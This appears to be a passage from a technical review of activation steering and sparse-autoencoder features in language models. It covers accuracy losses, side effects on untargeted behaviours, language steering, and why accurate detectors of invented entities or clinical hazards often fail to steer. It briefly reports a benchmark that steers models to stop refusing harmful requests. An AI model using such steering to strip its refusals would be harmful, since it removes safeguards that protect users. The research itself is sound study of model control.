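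Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting offers the best overall balance, in line with its lead on AxBench. But the prompts hardly changed the models' behaviour, raising the 70B model's behaviour score by 0.02 points, compared with 0.48 for steering. A model of that size can surely write a funny or emotional explanation when asked, so the prompts were probably weak. A prompt that changed the style as much as steering did might also have reduced accuracy, and the experiment does not show by how much.

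On the 8B model, adding the prompt to the steering raised the behaviour score by half a point and accuracy by 6.6 points, so steering alone lost more accuracy than that level of behaviour required. A possible explanation, if Auto Steer sets features to fixed values as clamping does, is that the prompt had already activated some of them, so the edit changed them less. On the 70B model, adding the prompt also raised accuracy but weakened the behaviour.

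### Which behaviours cost the most

Accuracy varied widely between requests. When Sprejer and colleagues steered the 8B model to be persuasive, it scored 61.4%, and "concise" and "diplomatic" both gave 60.8%. These scores represent about five or six fewer correct answers than the control average, a difference that could be due to chance. "Emotional" gave 33.3%, "humorous" 32.2% and "educational" 24.7%, about the same as guessing among four options. On the 70B model, "educational" gave 62.0%, but "motivational" gave only 36.3%.

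Steering towards educational and accessible explanations lowered accuracy by more than 41 points from the 66.1% scored by the paired control answers, even though this style should suit an exam answer better than jokes or emotional language. Adding the prompt brought the score back up to 50.9%. This supports Sprejer and colleagues' view that most of the damage comes from how steering changes the activations rather than from the behaviour itself.

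The ranking of behaviours may mostly reflect how much each edit changed the text. Control answers to the exam questions already scored about 4 to 5 for being professional, diplomatic, analytical and technical, so steering had little to add. Humour and emotion started near 1, and steering typically raised them to between 4 and 5. Auto Steer chose different features and values for each request, and Sprejer and colleagues tested only its default strength. "Educational" may have done so badly because the tool chose poor edits for it. A weaker edit, or one with different features, might have made the answers accessible with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

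### Wrong answers and missing answers

The models had to mark their final choice with an answer tag, and a response without a valid tag counted as wrong. The accuracy scores therefore count both wrong choices and missing tags as errors. Sprejer and colleagues report that missing tags were strongly correlated with incoherent responses, which were common under steering.

If steering left accuracy unchanged whenever the model gave a valid tag, missing tags in 28% of the 8B model's responses and 14% of the 70B model's would account for the whole loss. For "educational" on the 8B model, the share would have to be 63%. The loss probably comes partly from missing tags and partly from less accurate answers. The user doesn't get a correct answer in either case, but a model that can no longer solve the problem is different from one that solves it and then rambles instead of giving the answer.

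Sprejer and colleagues also found that more coherent answers were more often correct. Across all responses, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.302 for the 8B model and 0.307 for the 70B model. Responses rated near 1 for coherence were correct 30% to 35% of the time, and those rated 5 were correct 70% to 90% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that steering disrupts both the wording of answers and the computation behind accurate reasoning.

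A correlation of 0.3 means that coherence accounts for about 9% of the variance in correctness, and several causes could produce it:

- Steering can lower both scores separately. Suppose half the responses are unsteered, with a coherence of 5 and an accuracy of 64.1%, and half are steered, with a coherence of 2 and an accuracy of 46.3%. Coherence then says nothing about accuracy within either half, but the correlation over all responses is 0.18.
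- Hard questions can lead to both muddled reasoning and wrong answers, even without steering.
- The scoring rule counts rambling responses without a tag as wrong, whatever the model had worked out.
- The judge may rate an explanation as less coherent because it contains a mistake.

Sprejer and colleagues report that the pattern holds across all methods and requests, so the first explanation is not enough on its own. The other three could still apply within each condition. Comparing steered and unsteered answers to the same questions, using only responses with a valid tag, would remove some of this ambiguity. So would reading the probabilities of the four options directly instead of having the model write an answer.

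### How far a model can be pushed before its scores fall

Sprejer and colleagues expect their results to carry over to similar techniques, but warn against generalising too far from one tool, one strength, one exam and one family of models. In an older experiment, accuracy depended heavily on strength. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features, most related to social bias and politics, at nine strengths from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU stayed roughly level for all 29 features between −5 and 5, and dropped sharply outside that range. The range was similar on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research.

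The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) shows how a model completed a sentence beginning "I asked the nurse a question, and" as researchers amplified a feature for awareness of gender bias. At a strength of 5, the model completed the sentence and added a comment about nursing as a historically female profession. At 12, it ignored the nurse, wrote about men in elementary teaching and ended with a garbled question.

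Steering within the range from −5 to 5 can still reduce accuracy on some tasks. Setting Templeton and colleagues' addition feature to five times its maximum made the same model get 1 times 2 wrong. A broad exam would be unlikely to reveal such damage, because few of its questions involve any one feature. Anthropic also estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question, which added enough noise to hide small gains or losses.

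Auto Steer's default settings have no equivalent on Anthropic's scale. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, used a unit that allows comparisons between models. They divided the length of the added vector by the typical length of an activation at that layer:

$$\rho = \frac{\alpha}{\bar r}.$$

If activations typically have a length of 50, a $\rho$ of 0.2 means adding a vector of length 10. Yu and colleagues steered 11 models towards or away from moral concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty, and measured their accuracy on MMLU. With difference-in-means vectors at a $\rho$ of 0.2 in either direction, no model lost more than 2.25 percentage points. At a $\rho$ of 0.4, several lost more than 4 points, and the largest reported loss was 5.2 points.

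Yu and colleagues also summed the decoder directions of ten SAE features for each moral concern and steered along the result. At a $\rho$ of 0.2, three models lost at most 1.3 points, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 3.45 points when the features were amplified and 3.40 when they were suppressed. These nearly equal losses suggest that the disturbance itself did the damage, since increasing and decreasing concern for fairness would be unlikely to harm exam answers equally. They steered only at the last token of the prompt, so applying the same strength at every token of a long answer could reduce accuracy more.

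The loss of accuracy also depends on the steering method. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares methods on Llama-3.3-70B, the larger of the two models in the Auto Steer experiment. One method kept the MMLU score within about 3 points of the unsteered score when steering towards either honesty or compassion. Another largely preserved the model's abilities when steering towards compassion but lowered the score by 16 points when steering towards honesty. This second method relies on a boundary between honest and dishonest activations. In this model, neutral text falls on the dishonest side, so the method corrected it unnecessarily.

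An unchanged score can also mean that the model was barely steered. *PERSONA* (2026) controls personality with a steering strength set separately for each input. Its MMLU scores stayed level or rose slightly, but the system set strengths close to zero on those questions. This is a sensible way to preserve accuracy, but it does not show that a model with a strongly altered personality would answer as well. *YaPO* (2026), which steers models towards particular cultures with trained vectors, also reports scores close to the unsteered ones.

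### Changes in behaviours that nobody steered

Exam scores can miss most of what steering changes. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark first released in 2025 as SteeringControl, steered three models with about two to eight billion parameters (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) and measured the side effects. They used five methods, none of which relies on SAE features, to reduce bias, reduce made-up claims or stop the models from refusing harmful requests. They then tested each steered model on the behaviours they had not targeted, and summarised the changes as

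$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\bigl(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\bigr)^2},$$

where $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ and $n$ is the number of datasets. Changes of +8, −6, 0 and 0 points give an entanglement of 5, although their average is only 0.5. The measure thus captures how far scores move, whether they rise or fall.

Reasoning changed least, by under 2% on average regardless of the steering target. The largest changes were in moral and political judgments and in social behaviours, such as flattering the user or prolonging a conversation. These changed by over 10% on Llama-3.1-8B and about 5% on the other two models. In the worst case, a social behaviour deteriorated by 76%. Steering against made-up claims shifted Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

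The reasoning result looks much better than the Auto Steer losses, but Siu and colleagues had excluded the most disruptive settings. They discarded any combination of layer and strength that shifted next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of more than 0.1. Without this filter, the total side effects of steering often more than doubled. One of their two main reasoning tests was GPQA, on which small models score little better than guessing and so have little accuracy to lose. The other, a set of easier science questions called ARC-Challenge, leaves more room for accuracy to fall.

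Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic found similar side effects with single SAE features. Moving an anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs raised it by only 3.9%. Prompts about abortion also affected answers about immigration. The model chose anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time when told to generally support abortion rights and 51.5% of the time when told to generally oppose them. Some side effects therefore probably come from associations between opinions that the model learned in training, and both steering and prompting can trigger these associations.

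Two features in the Anthropic study were more useful. Amplifying either the neutrality feature or the multiple-perspectives feature reduced bias scores in all nine categories of BBQ. The neutrality feature slightly lowered BBQ accuracy, while the multiple-perspectives feature left it unchanged. The neutrality feature may have made the model more likely to answer "cannot be determined" in general, which would explain both of its effects and could also account for CorrSteer's gains on BBQ.

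### Steering the output language

Style and task are harder to separate when the user wants the answer in another language. In *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for SAE features that activate in only one language. They ran 1,000 sentences in six languages through three models, and scored each feature by its activation in the target language minus its average activation in the other five. They also used this score as the steering strength. If a feature activates at 50 on German sentences and 2 on the others, steering adds 48 times its decoder direction, so the change is about as large as the natural difference between the languages.

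In the first test, the models had to translate English sentences. Only the prompted models were told the target language. Steering produced the right language over 92% of the time, compared with about 97% for prompting. But the average BLEU score against reference translations was 11.8 with steering and 32.1 with prompting.

Zwirner and colleagues found that most of the steered translations were correct despite their low BLEU scores. The models had kept writing after the translation, in one case adding a long string of 2s and full stops. BLEU penalises such additions so heavily that a perfect translation of 30 words followed by 90 irrelevant ones would score only about 24 out of 100. As with the missing answer tags, much of the measured loss may come from the models failing to finish their answers properly.

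In the second test, Llama-3.1-8B had to reply in another language to questions about an English passage. GPT-4 judged its answers to 100 questions per language.

| Language | Method | In the right language | Correct, of those | Correct and in the right language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Prompt | 36% | 75% | 27% |
| German | Steering | 38% | 71% | 27% |
| German | Both | 84% | 71% | 60% |
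| Spanish | Prompt | 29% | 62% | 18% |
| Spanish | Steering | 80% | 55% | 44% |
| Spanish | Both | 95% | 67% | 64% |
| Chinese | Prompt | 20% | 65% | 13% |
| Chinese | Steering | 82% | 58% | 46% |
| Chinese | Both | 96% | 57% | 55% |

The last column, which Zwirner and colleagues call overall accuracy, is essentially the product of the other two, so a correct answer in the wrong language counts as a failure. Adding steering to the prompt more than doubled this score in German and more than tripled it in Spanish and Chinese. The whole gain came from the model answering more often in the requested language. Among answers in that language, steering alone was 4 to 7 points less accurate than prompting, but the prompted figures come from only 20 to 36 answers per language, so these differences could be due to chance.

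For a user who needs a Spanish answer, this is an improvement, and a rare case in which steering beats a prompt on a task with right answers. But the prompt was at a disadvantage because the experiment used the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which was not trained to follow instructions. Zwirner and colleagues also tested three features per language on these questions and reported the best one, while they tried only one wording of the prompt. Steering would add much less to an instruction-tuned model that reliably answers in Spanish when asked.

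## Features that detect an error but do not correct it

Steering can target accuracy directly by amplifying a feature that is active when the model is about to make a mistake, in the hope that the model then avoids it. Two studies from 2026 tried this, one with questions about invented places and people and the other with messages about patients. In both, probes separated the problem cases from the ordinary ones almost perfectly, but amplifying SAE features linked to the problem cases corrected no errors. An earlier study amplified a similar feature in the model used for the invented places and people, and the model then refused nearly every question about unfamiliar names, so amplifying SAE features can sometimes change how a model responds to such questions.

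### Questions about places that do not exist

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B model 50 questions about things that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 matched questions about real things. The model should decline to name a capital for Norlandia, which the researchers call a refusal. On a larger set of 100 invented entities, the model made up an answer about 70% of the time.

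The model's activations distinguish questions about real entities from questions about invented ones. A probe reached an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 of 26 onwards. At layer 22, one SAE feature was active on 88% of the invented entities and on none of the real ones. Part of the difference may be due to spelling, since names like Norlandia break into unusual word pieces. The length of the name's input vector, before any layer had processed it, was enough to classify 83% of the questions correctly. Galeone and colleagues argue against a purely superficial explanation, because one attention head also separated obscure real entities from famous ones with an AUROC of 0.993. But obscure names probably contain rarer word pieces too.

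Steering with these signals mostly failed. When the researchers amplified the SAE feature up to 50 times, the model refused no more often and got two questions about real entities wrong. Disabling the 500 neurons that best distinguished the groups changed nothing. A difference-in-means vector separated invented from real entities perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often.

One detector also worked for steering. The researchers built it from the model's output weights, which contain one vector for each token. Adding a token's vector to the last activation makes the model more likely to write that token. They averaged the vectors for five cautious opening words ("I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It" and "This") and subtracted the average for five that suggest a confident or made-up answer ("The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo" and "1"). The resulting vector separated invented from real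 entities with an AUROC of about 1. Adding it in layers 20 to 25 at a strength of 15 reduced made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%, and the model still answered all 50 questions about real entities.

This direction removed 30 percentage points of made-up answers, a sizeable effect, although Galeone and colleagues describe it as a detection direction that barely steers. Their results better fit the narrower claim that directions derived from the model's processing of the question failed to produce refusals, while the one derived from its output words had some success.

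### How a detector can miss the control

To explain the failures, Galeone and colleagues measured the angle between a direction that detects invented entities and one that produces refusals. They built the refusal direction from output words too, subtracting the average vector for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It" from the average for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I". The cosine of the angle between two directions $u$ and $v$ is

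$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For the two word-based directions it was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees.

We can picture each question as a point on a map, where points further east have less familiar names and points further north are closer to being refused. The real entities lie 5 km west of the centre and the invented ones 5 km east, all on the same line of latitude. The model refuses only if a point lies north of a border 3 km north of that line. East is therefore a perfect direction for detecting invented entities, but moving a point east never takes it across the border. If the detection direction instead points 83 degrees away from north, a 10 km push along it moves the point only 1.2 km north, and reaching the border takes a push of 25 km.

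Nearly perpendicular directions are normal in a space with thousands of dimensions. Two random directions in $n$ dimensions have an average cosine of zero and typically differ from it by about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, which gives

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2304}} = \frac{1}{48} \approx 0.02.$$

The measured cosine of 0.12 is therefore about six times what chance would typically produce. Galeone and colleagues found values from 0.12 to 0.20 in four models from three families, and almost the same value in Gemma-2-2B before and after instruction tuning. They interpret this small positive cosine as a consistent property of language models.

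The choice of words may explain most of it. "I" is among the promoted words in both directions, "The" is among the subtracted words in both, and "It" is promoted in one and subtracted in the other. If all the word vectors were equally long and perpendicular to one another, these three words alone would produce a cosine of

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{20} + \tfrac{1}{20} - \tfrac{1}{20}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{5}}\;\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}}} \approx 0.11.$$

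The researchers used the same word lists in every model, so the same overlap could make the cosine look consistent across models. The difference-in-means vector avoids this problem because it uses no chosen words. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06, so the main finding that this detector is almost perpendicular to refusal still stands.

A layer after the intervention can respond to a change along one direction by moving the activation along the refusal direction. Steering along the first direction would then cause refusals, even though the two directions are perpendicular. The angle between them at a single layer doesn't show whether this happens.

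### One direction for output format

Galeone and colleagues contrast invented entities with a behaviour that a single direction both detects and controls. When they asked Gemma-2-2B for answers in JSON, a standard data format, it always wrapped them in the three backticks that mark a block of code. They subtracted the output vector for the backticks from the one for an opening brace, the character that begins a JSON object. Adding the result in layers 20 to 25 at a strength of 3.5 removed the backticks from the answers to all 32 simple arithmetic questions, and every answer remained valid and correct. At strengths below 2.5, it removed none. None of 100 random directions affected the backticks.

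The same direction detects the format because, by those layers, the model is already computing whether to write the brace or the backticks. Measuring the activation along this output feature therefore shows which one the model is about to write. A probe for invented names at layer 5 instead detects an input feature, a property of the question, long before the model has computed its reply. When the researchers built a format detector from activations, as they had for invented entities, it too was almost perpendicular to the direction that controlled the format.

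### A rotation of 15 degrees

If the detection direction points the wrong way, turning it towards refusal might help. Galeone and colleagues combined the two word-based directions as

$$d(\theta) = \cos\theta \; d_{\text{detect}} + \sin\theta \; d_{\perp},$$

where $d_{\perp}$ is the part of the refusal direction that is perpendicular to the detection direction. A rotation of 15 degrees keeps 97% of the detection direction and raises the cosine with refusal from 0.12 to about 0.37. They tested it at a strength of 15 on 115 new questions.

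| Questions | Result measured | Unsteered | Rotated direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 with obviously invented names | Refused | 40% | 73% |
| 30 with plausible inventions | Refused | 13% | 60% |
| 25 easy, about real things | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| 20 obscure, about real things | Correct | 100% | 95% |
| 10 about real things that sound invented | Correct | 60% | 60% |

The model refused 24 more of the 60 invented questions and wrongly refused only one of the 55 real ones. This is an improvement in task performance, and a rare case in which a constant push made the model more selective. But it doesn't show that the rotation helped, because the researchers compared the rotated direction only with no steering. They had compared different angles in an earlier test with 20 invented entities. The unsteered model refused 12, the unrotated detection direction raised this to 17, and the 15-degree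 rotation raised it to 18. The one-question difference is no evidence that rotation matters, and Galeone and colleagues acknowledge that the test was too small to choose between angles.

They also conclude that the cosine between the detecting and controlling directions does not predict whether a behaviour is steerable. When they built detectors from activations, this cosine was near the chance level for both format and invented entities, although only format was easy to control. There is also no single detection direction, since the word-based detector and the difference in means both separated invented from real entities almost perfectly but had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other. The two behaviours differed in whether the controlling direction also worked as a detector. For format, its AUROC was close to 1, while the refusal direction, which controls the response to invented entities,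 separated them from real ones with an AUROC of only about 0.7.

The other models support this conclusion. Llama-3.2-1B had a cosine of 0.20 and, without steering, refused every question about invented entities, while Gemma-2-2B had a cosine of 0.12 and made up most of its answers. Galeone and colleagues infer that detecting an invented entity and acting on it are separate computations. However, Llama answered questions about real entities and refused those about invented ones, so some information about the difference must reach its output. The result shows only that this information does not depend on the detection direction they measured.

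### An entity feature that does change refusals

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found SAE features that affect refusals in the same model. They worked with tens of thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the base version of Gemma-2-2B gave at least two correct facts about it, and unknown if every answer was wrong. For each SAE feature $j$ and entity type $t$, they measured how often the feature was active on the last token of the name, and scored it by

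$$s_j = \min_t \left(f_{j,t}^{\text{unknown}} - f_{j,t}^{\text{known}}\right).$$

Taking the minimum rules out features that recognise only one type of unknown entity, such as basketball players. The best feature for unknown entities was at layer 15, and the best for known entities was at layer 13.

Amplifying the unknown-entity feature made the instruction-tuned model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, across all entity types. Amplifying the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly. Steering with random SAE features served as a control. The effects were smaller in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

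Another experiment shows that steering along a direction can control refusal even when that direction is nearly perpendicular to a refusal direction. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) steered Gemma-4-12B along a familiarity direction, the difference in means between well-known Polish athletes and obscure or invented ones. Its cosine with a refusal direction from a later layer was −0.14. Pushing against familiarity raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%, and pushing towards it lowered refusals about unfamiliar ones from 73% to zero.

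| | Galeone and colleagues | Ferrando and colleagues | Brzezinka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-4-12B |
| Direction | SAE feature for invented names | SAE feature for unknown entities | Difference in means |
| Layer | 22 | 15 | 30 |
| Steered tokens | During generation | End of the name and end of the prompt | All |
| Strength | Up to 50 times the feature's activation | About twice the length of an activation | Up to 0.39 times the length of an activation |
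| Effect on refusals | None | Almost 100% on unknown entities | From 0% to 100%, depending on the sign |

The difference in layers may explain why only one of the two SAE features worked. Ferrando and colleagues found that amplifying their feature weakens later heads' attention to the entity's name. Two heads that retrieve facts about the entity are at layers 18 and 20, so an edit at layer 15 changes their input, whereas an edit at layer 22 comes too late to affect them. The word-based directions could still work in layers 20 to 25 because they act on the model's choice of words and don't depend on the earlier heads.

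*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) reports a similar pattern at layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B. Features with labels such as "unclear or undetermined" had no effect on an agent's action, while features tied to the opening words of its possible replies changed it.

The strengths are harder to compare because Galeone and colleagues do not report the length of the vector they added to amplify the SAE feature. Their figures for the word-based vectors are also inconsistent. They describe a strength of 3.5 as 0.6% of an activation's length, which implies a length of about 580, but elsewhere they put activation length in the last layers at about 70. The layer-22 feature may therefore have been amplified much less strongly than the layer-15 one.

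The stronger effect also does not show that the model normally relies on the layer-15 feature. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) repeated the steering and confirmed that it raised refusals from 33% to 79% of 400 questions about unknown entities. They then set the feature to a high value within its natural range, at the name's last token only. Refusals rose by 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A value beyond that range raised them by 12 points.

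Che and Li also paired questions about known and unknown entities and copied the feature's value from one to the other. This reproduced only about 12% of the natural difference in refusals, again indistinguishable from zero. Ferrando and colleagues had reported that refusals fell sharply when they changed the weights so that no part of the model could write along the feature's direction, which suggests that the model uses this direction. Both results can hold because the weight change acts at every layer and token, while the copied value affects one token at one layer.

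This feature is also a much worse detector than the probe that failed to steer. Che and Li measured its AUROC at 0.745, compared with 1.000 for the difference-in-means vector that reduced refusals. The figures come from different question sets, but they fit the AxBench finding that better detectors do not necessarily steer better.

Amplifying a feature can make a model refuse more often without making its responses more correct. With the unknown-entity feature amplified, Gemma-2-2B also refused to answer a question about a famous basketball player. In Brzezinka's experiment, the steering that ended refusals about unfamiliar athletes made the model invent biographies for all of them, and steering the opposite way made it refuse to describe every athlete it could have described. Steering controlled refusals almost completely, but neither intervention made the model better at deciding when to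 refuse. Brzezinka tested only 42 athletes per group and used the same athletes to build the steering direction, so the exact rates may not hold for others.

### Missed emergencies in 400 clinical cases

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether steering can correct mistakes with medical consequences. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B 400 short cases, each a patient's message or a note about a patient, and asked it to identify any hazard and recommend what to do. Physicians judged that 144 cases contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction or an emergency in pregnancy. The model flagged 65 of these (45%) and missed 79. It raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 harmless cases.

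A probe on the activations at layer 23 separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers then tried to steer the model towards detecting the hazards it had missed. They trained an SAE on layer 14, found 3,695 features whose activity differed significantly between hazardous and harmless cases, and clamped the top 20 to their mean activation on the hazards the model had detected. They also computed a difference-in-means vector at layer 23, from the average activation on missed hazards to the average on detected ones.

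| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected (of 79) | Correct detections spoiled (of 65) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hazard features at their mean | 0 | 0 |
| 20 hazard features at twice their mean | 0 | 0 |
| Random SAE features | 0 | 0 |
| Difference vector, strength 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Difference vector, strength 10 | 19 | 4 |

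At best, steering raised the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80, which is 56% of the total. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model internally encodes nearly perfect information about the hazards but does not act on it, and that current steering methods cannot reliably make it do so.

Their headline figure for the gap, 53 percentage points, is the AUROC of 98.2% minus the detection rate of 45.1%. This subtraction has no clear meaning, because a detection rate depends on how many false alarms one accepts, whereas AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds. Accuracy gives a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of the cases correctly and the model 70%, a gap of 26 points.

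Some of that gap comes from how the researchers scored the answers. A program searched each answer for phrases such as "call 911" and "call your doctor". But the prompt told the model that it was advising a care coordinator, so the model often wrote that someone should contact the patient's healthcare provider, which the program did not recognise. With an improved list of phrases, the unsteered model's detection rate rose from 45% to 73%. About 40 of the 79 apparent misses were therefore answers that recommended urgent action in other words.

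Basu and colleagues say that this problem affects steered and unsteered answers equally and so does not bias the comparison. But it could bias the difference vector. If half of the "missed" answers differed from the "detected" ones mainly in wording, the vector would partly represent wording. Steering along it could then change "contact the patient's provider" to "call your doctor", and the program would count this as a correction even though the advice was the same.

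### What the probe may have recognised

Of the 400 cases, a physician wrote 200, and the other 200 are real messages from a health programme. The physician-written cases include 132 hazards, while the real messages include only 12. A classifier that recognised only the source could label every physician-written case hazardous and every real message harmless. It would catch 132 of the 144 hazards and clear 188 of the 256 harmless cases, for an accuracy of 80% and an AUROC of 0.83. The probe does better than that, so it must use more than the source, but its score is weaker evidence of medical knowledge than it seems.

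The probe already had an AUROC of 0.964 at layer 0, before most of the model's processing, and it used activations averaged over all the words of the case. Much of the signal may come from vocabulary alone, since a case that mentions chest pain or an overdose is easy to tell from a routine request. The probe's accuracy shows that the text contains enough clues to identify the hazards, but not that the model has identified them. Training and testing the probe only on the physician-written cases would remove the difference in source, but not the effect of individual words.

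The SAE has the same problem. Its 3,695 hazard-related features make up 23% of the dictionary, far more than one would expect if they represented medical danger specifically, whereas a difference in style between the two sources would affect many features at once. Basu and colleagues also trained the SAE on only 62,662 tokens, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. On average, 1,455 features were active on each token, more than four times as many as in the much larger SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, so the SAE may not have isolated any single concept.

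### Why clamping changed nothing at all

The exact zeros in the table are surprising, because even a random disturbance usually changes a few answers. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. This is possible, since the clamping was applied at layer 14 of 28, but it may also have been too weak to affect the answers.

With 1,455 of 16,384 features active at a time, the average feature is active on about 9% of tokens. A feature with an activation of 10 on those tokens and 0 on the rest would have a mean of 0.9 over all tokens. If the researchers took the target value from such a mean, clamping the feature to 0.9, or to 1.8 at double strength, would weaken it on the tokens where it had been active and raise it only slightly on the others. In Claude 3 Sonnet, by contrast, interesting effects usually required values above the feature's natural maximum.

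Steering with random SAE features also changed nothing, so the test could not have shown whether hazard features have any special effect. The zero effects are interpretable only if the same procedure can change the model's answers at all. One could check this, for example, by increasing the steering strength until the text becomes incoherent.

The difference vector gave better results, but they are also uncertain. Basu and colleagues built it from the same 144 cases they tested it on. In 3,584 dimensions, a vector built this way would partly separate even two groups chosen at random, so its effect on new cases could be smaller. At a strength of 1, the difference vector and a random direction each corrected as many answers as they spoiled. Some of these changes may come from how the model generated its answers, because it used random sampling for the baseline but always chose the most likely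 token when steered. At a strength of 5, the difference vector gained ten cases overall and the random direction lost six, but the researchers did not finish testing random directions at a strength of 10.

The table also omits the harmless cases. A vector that made the model recommend urgent care for everyone would correct every miss without losing any correct detections, but it would be useless for triage. If steering had caused false alarms in the 216 correctly cleared cases at the same rate as it corrected misses, it would have added 52 false alarms for 15 additional detections. The paper does not report the actual number of new false alarms.

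### What an accurate detector can and cannot do

A high AUROC shows that the activations contain information that separates two groups of inputs. Many directions can separate the same groups, so a high AUROC does not identify the direction the model uses. It also does not show how moving an activation along one of these directions affects later layers.

Vectors that detect a behavior accurately can sometimes also steer it. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) used difference-in-means vectors that distinguished empathic from task-focused text with an AUROC between 0.996 and 1.000 in three models. Steering succeeded 62% and 65% of the time in two of them. In the third, adding empathy succeeded 94% of the time, but removing it produced empty or repetitive text. The detectors were almost equally accurate, so their accuracy could not have predicted these differences.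 The test set had only 15 pairs of texts.

Even a direction with perfect control over the model's behavior would not correct errors selectively if researchers added the same amount to every question. Suppose a model gets 50 questions about invented entities and 50 about real ones. Without steering, it refuses 15 of the invented ones and answers all the real ones correctly, for 65 correct responses. A push that makes it refuse everything lowers the total to 50. A system that applies the push only when a perfect detector finds an invented entity gets all 100 right. The detector determines when to intervene and the push changes the answer, so the two directions can be perpendicular without any loss. The system could even do without steering and return a fixed refusal whenever the detector fires. Basu and colleagues likewise suggest using the probe as an independent monitor that sends doubtful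 cases to a person.

Such a monitor is useful only to the extent that it detects the errors that matter, and unfamiliar names are easier to detect than wrong answers. Across four models, Brzezinka found that probes separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. In the three models that never refuse, the same probes predicted wrong answers about real entities with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.91, though the 0.91 rests on only seven entities that the model usually got right. Ferrando and colleagues searched for features that predict wrong answers directly, and the best one they report for an earlier two-billion-parameter Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.73.

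Refusal is also an unusually easy correction because the same response suits every invented entity, whereas a question about a real entity needs a specific fact. Che and Li tested whether the known-entity feature helps the model provide such facts. They used 500 pairs of questions in which one question used an entity's common name and the other used a rare alias, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Using the common name raised both accuracy, by 11.2 points, and the feature's activation. Copying the whole activation at one token from the common-name question into the alias question raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the feature's value changed it by −0.2 points. The activation at that token contained the information the model needed to answer better, but almost none of it was in the known-entity feature.

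## How the effect of a direction changes with strength, input and layer

A direction can help in one experiment and do harm in another because researchers add it at different strengths, in different layers and to different questions. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained vectors for which strength changes more than the degree of the result. Most accounts of steering assume that it changes only the degree, so that adding more of a wedding vector makes the model write more about weddings.

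### One vector for four tasks

Hewitt tests two assumptions that Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, set out in 2024. The first is that adding vectors combines their concepts. If one vector makes a reply formal and another makes it French, adding both should make it formal French. The second is that scaling a vector changes the intensity of its concept or the model's confidence in it, but not the concept itself.

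In the first experiment, Hewitt found a single vector that steers for a different task at each of four strengths, without producing the other three behaviours. One of the tasks is to reply with negative sentiment. In the second experiment, two vectors each steer for their own task, but their sum steers for a third task unrelated to either.

Hewitt trained the vectors by gradient descent to make example responses to a task more likely. A penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence discourages other changes to the model's predictions.

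A small example shows how strength can select a behaviour. Suppose a later layer combines three neurons that all read the steered direction:

$$t(\alpha) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha - 1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha - 2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha - 3).$$

The result, $t$, is 0 up to a strength of 1, rises to 1 at a strength of 2, and is 0 again from 3 onwards. If $t$ triggers a behaviour, that behaviour appears only at strengths between 1 and 3, and other groups of neurons could respond to other ranges. Thresholds can also give two vectors an effect together that neither has alone. If each vector raises a neuron's input by 1 and the neuron becomes active above 1.5, only their sum activates it.

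One objection is that Hewitt trained these vectors to behave strangely. A vector has thousands of adjustable numbers and the first experiment sets only four targets, so the result shows that such behavior is possible without showing that it is typical of features found in ordinary activations. Hewitt replies that nobody has defined what makes a vector natural. Averages of activations are odd too, and trained vectors often steer better than averages or SAE features. Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly in some contexts, and that a good definition of naturalness might exclude the counterexamples.

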